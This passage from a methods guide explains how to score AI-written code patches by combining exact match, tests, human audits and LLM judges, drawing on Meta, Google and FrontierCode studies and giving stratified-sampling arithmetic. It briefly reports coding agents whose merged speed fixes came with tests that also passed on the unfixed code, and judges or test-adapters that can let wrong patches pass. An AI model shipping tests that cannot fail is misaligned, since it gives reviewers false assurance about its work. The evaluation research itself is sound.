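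Merged changes can also be wrong. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) timed 30 merged fixes that coding agents had written to make programs faster. Eighteen clearly sped up the main workload, while nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Many of the fixes came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases those tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they couldn't have shown that the fix worked. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers merged 73.5% of the AI refactorings studied, but many of the merged ones introduced new warnings from a code-quality checker.

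Exact match has the same problem if a dataset's reference patches are merged fixes written by agents, because some of those fixes don't do what they are described as doing.

### What programmers at Meta did with suggested patches

Maddila and colleagues could compare exact match with the behaviour of programmers who were not trying to score patches. Their system at Meta reads a reviewer's comment on a proposed change and suggests a patch that carries out the request. The programmer who wrote the change can apply the suggestion or ignore it.

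They compared three models. One was GPT-4o, without further training. They had trained the other two on Meta's own code and on pairs of review comments and patches. SmallLSFT had 2,900 such pairs and LargeLSFT had 64,000. Before release, each model answered 206 comments from past reviews, and an answer counted as an exact match if the whole file was identical to the version that the programmer had submitted in response to the comment. The company then used the models in its real review system, one after another:

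| | GPT-4o | SmallLSFT | LargeLSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches on 206 past comments | 122 (59.2%) | 130 (63.1%) | 140 (68.0%) |
| Patches applied, as a share of actionable comments | 10.5% | 16.1% | 19.75% |
| Patches applied, as a share of patches shown | 21.3% | 27.6% | 28.7% |

An actionable comment is one that asks for a change to the code. The GPT-4o rates come from the second of two trials, and the rate in the first was 10.7% of actionable comments. The paper's introduction gives 13%, but its results table has the lower figures.

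Exact match ranked the three models in the same order as the programmers did. That is encouraging, but three models would fall into the same order by chance one time in six. The difference in matches is also less certain than it looks. If GPT-4o and LargeLSFT had answered separate sets of 206 comments, the test would be

z = (0.680 − 0.592) ÷ 0.047 ≈ 1.85

where 0.047 is the standard error of the difference. The usual 5% level requires 1.96, so 122 against 140 matches would not be significant.

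Both models answered the same comments, so a paired test would be more suitable. It uses only the d comments on which exactly one model matched. LargeLSFT had 18 more matches, so z = 18 ÷ √d, and its lead would be significant if d were 84 or less. If the two models' successes were unrelated, d would be about 96. Models tend to succeed on the same easy cases, so the real d is probably lower than that, and the lead may well be significant. d can't be calculated from the published percentages, which is a good reason to publish the verdict for each case.

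The differences in production were much clearer. For actionable comments, the differences between GPT-4o and SmallLSFT and between SmallLSFT and LargeLSFT were both statistically significant, with p-values well below 0.001. LargeLSFT had 15% more exact matches than GPT-4o, but programmers applied its patches almost twice as often.

### Why 68% and 20% don't measure the same thing

The two rates in the table cover different comments, so they don't show that programmers rejected most of the patches that exact match would have accepted. For the 206 test cases, experienced engineers had removed comments that were unclear or didn't call for a change, and fixes that didn't properly address the comment. In production, a language model decided which comments were actionable. In a check on 240 comments, 19% of those the model called actionable weren't, and no patch could have satisfied those.

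Programmers also never saw many of the patches, because the system showed a patch only if it passed the builds, style checks and tests, or if the reviewer approved it. It showed a patch for about 50% of actionable comments with GPT-4o, 59% with SmallLSFT and 69% with LargeLSFT (the second row of the table divided by the third). Among the patches programmers saw, LargeLSFT led SmallLSFT by only 1.2 points (p = 0.054). LargeLSFT's better result in production therefore came mostly from the filter, which consists largely of automatic checks, and only slightly from programmers' choices.

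The models also ran at different times. GPT-4o's second trial ended in December 2024, SmallLSFT ran until mid-January and LargeLSFT ran in February 2025. Programmers may have become more used to the suggestions or worked on different things over the holidays. The two GPT-4o trials gave almost the same rate a month apart, which suggests such changes were small, but only randomly assigning programmers to models could rule them out.

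Asking for verdicts this way also takes people's time. In the first trial, reviewers saw the suggested patches too and spent 6.7% longer looking at each change because they felt responsible for checking the AI's code. After Meta collapsed the suggestions for reviewers, the increase was no longer significant.

A programmer may ignore a patch because they have already fixed the problem or don't want to read the suggestion, rather than because they think it's wrong. In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019), developers received five patches for a bug. All five passed the tests, but only one was correct. The developers were reluctant to spend time on patches that changed a lot of code, and the correct patch for one of the bugs was large.

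The count of applied patches also depends partly on exact match. Some programmers copied a suggestion into their editor instead of clicking "Accept", so Maddila and colleagues checked whether the final version of the file had identical text at the suggested line numbers. This check misses programmers who pasted the patch and then renamed a variable or moved the code, and it wrongly counts those who ignored the suggestion but happened to write the same lines. The production figures therefore share some of the errors of the score they are meant to check, and both favour a model that writes code exactly as Meta's programmers do.

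## How to combine the methods in one evaluation

Text comparison, tests and human readers make different mistakes, and human readers cost by far the most. An evaluator with hundreds of candidate patches can use text comparison and tests to sort them into groups, then have people read a sample from each group. An automated judge, a language model that reads a patch and accepts or rejects it, can help sort patches that can't be tested.

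### The steps in order

1. Compare every candidate with its reference, first by text and then by AST match. Accept the matches provisionally, because the reference may be wrong.
2. Run the tests wherever the project builds, on the matches too. A match that fails usually means that the environment is broken or that the comparison covered only part of the change.
3. Give an automated judge the patches that are still unsettled. These are mainly the ones without a working build and, if the tests are weak, the ones that passed without matching.
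4. Draw a random sample from every group, including the rejected patches, and have people read it.
5. Report the result of each step separately, followed by the estimate from the sample.

The readers in step 4 need a written list of what a correct fix has to do, and they shouldn't know which group a patch came from. They should judge whether the patch fixes the reported bug. If they instead judge whether it is equivalent to the reference, every exact match will pass the audit automatically.

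Gharibi, Sadreddini and Fakhrahmad (2025), in *MultiMend*, used a similar procedure for a repair tool that they ran on 5,501 bugs. The tool kept the first candidate that passed the tests. One of the researchers then checked whether that patch was identical to the developer's or to one that others had already reviewed in public. If it was neither, he judged whether it was equivalent to the developer's, and consulted a colleague when unsure. For the benchmarks that have tests, they report how many patches passed, how many were correct and how many were identical to the developer's. Two of these benchmarks show why this is useful:

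| Benchmark | Bugs | Passed the tests | Judged correct | Identical to the developer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BugsInPy (Python projects) | 501 | 225 | 49 | 30 |
| RunBugRun (JavaScript contest programs) | 178 | 109 | 100 | 60 |

The tool's patches passed the tests for 45% of the bugs in BugsInPy and 61% of those in the second benchmark, but the researchers judged only 10% and 56% of the bugs to be correctly repaired. Exact match finds about 60% of the correct patches on both benchmarks, whereas passing the tests is much weaker evidence of a correct patch on BugsInPy, where the tests for most bugs aren't thorough.

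### A judge with a rubric that people have corrected

Three Google raters judged 52 patches for five bugs, each using their own rubric, a list of requirements for a valid fix. They agreed with a kappa of only 0.31. Shi and colleagues then had each rater judge the same patches again with another rater's rubric. Each rater's two sets of verdicts agreed with a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.49, so changing the rubric changed many of their answers. When two raters used the same rubric, kappa rose to between 0.53 and 0.84. The three then settled on a template for rubrics, and three new raters who used the resulting rubrics reached 0.66.

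A rubric in this format describes the cause of the bug, lists what a fix must do, and gives examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts the rubric from the bug description and the reference patch. One developer corrects the draft, and a second checks the corrections. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also the judge. It is given the bug description, the corrected rubric and a candidate patch, and it returns its reasoning and a verdict of valid or invalid. The developers review the rubric only once per bug, and it can then be used to judge any number of patches.

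The developers changed 44 of 50 drafts, mostly by deleting things. In 31 drafts they removed unnecessary demands, such as a rule that every change must be minimal. In 10 they removed or loosened requirements that only a fix like the developer's would have met.

To test the judge, three raters used the corrected rubrics to label 115 patches for 48 bugs, all of which made the failing test pass. After discussion they called 44 valid. The next table compares the judge's verdicts with theirs:

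| What the judge received | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected rubric | 78% | 65% | 93% |
| Uncorrected draft | 70% | 60% | 66% |
| Draft written without the template | 62% | 51% | 82% |
| Reference patch and no rubric | 69% | 56% | 84% |

A judge that rejected all 115 patches would also have scored 62% for accuracy. The corrections mattered most for recall. With the uncorrected drafts, the judge rejected a third of the valid patches, partly because they differed from the developer's, which is also why exact match rejects valid patches.

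With the corrected rubrics, the judge accepted 41 valid patches and 22 invalid ones. The raters had initially disagreed about 14 of those 22, so people also found many of these patches difficult to assess. The judge's rejections were much more reliable, with 49 of 52 correct.

This judge accepted 63 patches when only 44 were valid, so its raw acceptance rate is a poor estimate of the share of valid patches. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction:

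correct share = (accepted share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

Specificity is the share of incorrect patches that the judge rejects, here 49 of 71, or 69%. Shi and colleagues also ran the judge on 504 test-passing patches, and it accepted 57% of them. The formula corrects that figure to about 41%. With only 115 labelled patches, the estimates of the judge's error rates are rough, and the 95% interval runs from under 30% to over 50%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that such corrections become unstable when the labelled set is small.

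Shi and colleagues tested only one repair system, on bugs found by Google's sanitizers, which are tools that check a running program for errors such as misuse of memory. Their rubrics also mix correctness with style. One example requires the patch to set a variable's starting value in a particular C++ form, so a patch that set the same value another way would fail the rubric even if it worked. The judge's verdict therefore lies between "correct" and "mergeable". For five patches, the judge reported compilation errors although the patches had passed the test, which is a good reason to run the tests first.

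### A judge that has to trace the tests

Ugare and Chandra built a judge that compares a candidate with the reference and predicts whether the two are equivalent modulo tests. It is an agent that can open any file in the project, including the tests, but can't run the project's code. Its instructions contain a form with four parts:

1. Describe what each patch changes and what the tests check.
2. For each test, follow the code with each patch in place and predict whether the test passes.
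3. If the predictions differ, name the test that separates the patches. If they don't, explain why no test does.
4. Draw the conclusion from these steps.

The form helped the judge catch an error in the Django patch that called `format`. Without the form, the judge assumed that `format` was Python's built-in function and called the two patches equivalent. The form required the judge to look up the definition, which showed that the call would crash.

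Ugare and Chandra first tried this on 170 pairs of patches they had chosen to be hard, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. The form raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%, though the judge needed almost three times as many steps. Most of the gain came from equivalent pairs, where accuracy rose from 78% to 93%. For pairs that weren't equivalent, it rose only from 79% to 83%, so the judge still missed the difference in about one pair in six.

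They then took 200 patches from an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, half of which had passed the tests, and compared each with the reference. Text similarity classified 73% correctly, using the cut-off that worked best on those same patches. Opus classified 86% correctly from the task description and the two patches alone, 87% when it could explore the project, and 93% when it also had to fill in the form.

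The 93% comes from a set in which half the patches were good. Suppose the judge is wrong about 7% of good patches and 7% of bad ones, and only 100 of 1,000 patches are good. It would then accept 93 good patches and 63 bad ones, so about 40% of the patches it accepted would be bad. Anyone using the judge to score patches needs both error rates, and the paper doesn't give them separately for these 200 patches.

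The judge also inherits any weakness in the tests, so even a perfect judge would accept candidates D and E for `mean`. It is most useful for projects where the test files exist but nobody can get the code to build. Even there, it sometimes guessed an outside library's behavior from a function's name, or found a real difference between two patches but wrongly dismissed it.

### Errors that the judge shares with the candidate

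A model that mistakes `format` for the built-in function may write the faulty Django patch and later approve it for the same reason, so using the same model as a judge is unlikely to help.

Neither study measures how common such shared errors are. Claude models judged Gemini's patches in the 200-patch test, so accuracy could be lower when a model judges patches from its own family. At Google, the same model drafted the rubrics and applied them. The developers corrected factual errors in nine drafts, but the judge would probably have repeated any they missed.

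A judge from another company may share fewer of the candidate's errors. Running the code avoids shared errors, and so does human reading if the readers don't see the judge's explanation first. The scorer should also measure the judge's error rates separately for each model under test. If a judge is more lenient towards one model and the scorer applies the same correction to all of them, that model's score will be too high. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* treats this as the main risk of sharing one labelled set between models.

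### Estimating the share of correct patches

Take the simplest case, with only exact match and human readers. Of 1,000 patches, 200 match the reference. People read 50 of the matches and find 48 correct (96%), then read 200 of the other patches and find 60 correct (30%). Each group counts in proportion to its size:

correct share = 0.2 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 43.2%

The exact-match score is 20%. Patches that are both correct and exact matches make up 19.2% of all patches, and correct patches make up 43.2%, so exact match identifies about 44% of the correct patches (19.2 ÷ 43.2).

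To get the standard error, count each patch as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. In a group where a share p is correct, this number has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n random patches has variance p(1 − p) ÷ n. Multiplying an average by a weight multiplies its variance by the square of the weight. The two samples are independent, so their variances add:

SE² = 0.2² × (0.96 × 0.04) ÷ 50 + 0.8² × (0.30 × 0.70) ÷ 200 = 0.00003 + 0.00067 = 0.00070

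The standard error is the square root, 0.0265, or 2.65 percentage points. The 95% interval is 43.2 ± 1.96 × 2.65, or about 38% to 48%.

This interval is slightly too wide if the scorer cares only about these 1,000 patches, because people have already read a quarter of them. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact formula for fixed sets of model outputs, which multiplies each group's variance by the share still unread. That gives 39% to 48%. For new bugs of the same kind, the interval should be slightly wider than the first one, since another 1,000 patches wouldn't contain exactly 200 matches. These intervals assume one patch per bug. With ten patches per bug, verdicts on the same bug's patches would tend to agree, so the scorer should sample whole bugs instead of individual patches.

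### Why most of the audit should go to non-matches

Almost all of the variance in the example (0.00067 of 0.00070) comes from the non-matches. They are four times as numerous as the matches, and their verdicts are harder to predict. When 96% of a group is correct, reading one more patch from it changes little. The margin for 250 readings depends on how the scorer divides them:

| Matches read | Non-matches read | 95% margin |
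|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | ±10.2 points |
| 125 | 125 | ±6.5 points |
| 50 | 200 | ±5.2 points |
| 24 | 226 | ±5.0 points |

The last row shows the best possible division, which statisticians call Neyman allocation. It makes the number of readings in each group proportional to the group's size times √(p(1 − p)). Here that product is 0.2 × 0.196 = 0.039 for the matches and 0.8 × 0.458 = 0.367 for the rest, so 90% of the readings go to non-matches.

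In the third row, people read a quarter of each group. This is almost as good and doesn't require guessing p in advance, which is risky. Liu and colleagues tested a rule that allocated human labels according to an automatic scorer's confidence. In one set of answers, the scores in the top group were close to 1, so the rule gave that group five labels instead of 25. But people accepted only 77% of the group's answers, and the estimate's mean squared error was 72% higher than with proportional sampling. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional samples.

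Reading only 24 matches would also give only a rough idea of how many matches are wrong. Even if all 24 were correct, up to about 12% of the whole group could be wrong.

### What tests and a judge add to the estimate

Now suppose the scorer also runs the tests where possible and has a judge read the rest. The same 800 non-matches fall into four groups. People still read a quarter of each, and they still find 60 correct patches among the 200 they read:

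| Group | Patches | Read | Correct | Estimated correct in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 200 | 50 | 48 | 192 |
| No match, passes the tests | 200 | 50 | 40 | 160 |
| No match, fails the tests | 300 | 75 | 3 | 12 |
| No build, judge accepts | 120 | 30 | 16 | 64 |
| No build, judge rejects | 180 | 45 | 1 | 4 |

The estimate is still 432 correct patches in 1,000, but the same variance formula with five groups gives a margin of ±3.6 points instead of ±5.2. With only two groups, the scorer would need more than 500 readings to reach ±3.6. Barely half of the patches the judge accepts in this invented example are correct, but the judge still helps because the patches it accepts are correct far more often than the ones it rejects. Its mistakes don't bias the estimate, because only the human verdicts determine which patches count as correct.

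The three correct patches that failed the tests are also useful because they show that some tests are too strict. A scorer who read only passing patches would have missed them.

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) describes a more elaborate way to combine the two kinds of verdict, using the automatic scores to adjust the estimate itself. Such methods probably aren't worth the trouble here, because Liu and colleagues found that once outputs were sorted into ten groups by score, the best linear adjustment reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

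### Grading for whether maintainers would merge

To count mergeable patches rather than correct ones, the scorer has to turn a project's standards into checks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark built for this purpose. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task.

The grading method comes from the first version of FrontierCode, which Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Introducing FrontierCode*. It combines hidden tests, the project's own build and style checks, limits on which files and how many lines a patch may change, and a language model's review of the code against written criteria. If the model under test adds its own tests, the grader can run them on the faulty code, where they must fail. For some tasks, a language model first adapts the hidden tests to the names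 used in the candidate patch. This would solve the `get_annotation` problem in SWE-bench Verified, but the adapting model might change a test so much that a wrong patch passes.

Some criteria are blocking, meaning a maintainer would refuse a patch that failed any one of them. Such a patch scores zero, and any other patch gets the weighted total of the criteria it meets. The best model at the October 2026 launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. This isn't the share of its patches that a maintainer would merge, because a patch can meet every blocking criterion and still lose points for style.

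One task from the first version was to send all of a program's warnings through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. The patch failed a blocking criterion because a later change to `LOG_WARNING()` would affect only the first line.

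Before a task enters the benchmark, its author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a good solution that differs from the reference to see whether it fails. Anyone who builds a scoring script can use these checks to find both kinds of error with little effort. It's harder to say how well the whole method works, because Lu and colleagues report an 81% reduction compared with SWE-Bench Pro but describe it in one place as fewer false positives and in another as fewer misclassifications of any kind.

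In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the patch that the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition's audits often found that the merged patches overlooked edge cases, and once found a security vulnerability. These flaws are another reason to accept exact matches only provisionally.

### When to skip a step

With only 60 patches, people can read all of them, so the judge and the sampling are unnecessary. The judge is also unnecessary if nearly every project builds and an audit shows that the tests make few mistakes. If a project doesn't build, the scorer can't run the tests, but a judge may still be able to read them.

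People will most want to skip the audit, because it takes the most time. Without it, the scorer can still report how many patches matched the reference, passed the tests or satisfied the judge, but can't tell from any of those numbers what share of the patches is correct.

Exact match alone is defensible in two situations. The first is when the edits are tiny and each has one natural form, such as changing `<` to `<=` or reordering two swapped arguments. The scorer can check this by reading 50 non-matches. If one or two are correct, exact match is probably good enough, but if 15 are correct, as in the example of 1,000 patches, it isn't. The second is when there are no tests, as with BugAID, a set of 12 common JavaScript bugs. Gharibi and colleagues had little choice there and counted only the six patches identical to the developers'.

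The other situation is a quick comparison between versions of one model, for instance to choose between two checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training). The bugs, prompt and normalisation have to stay the same, and the scorer should compare the verdicts bug by bug. The comparison assumes that exact match misses about the same share of correct patches for each version. That is plausible for neighbouring checkpoints, but not if the training between them has changed how the model writes code. On HumanEval-Java, Silva and colleagues' second trained version had two fewer exact matches than the untrained model, although reviewers found it had repaired five more bugs.
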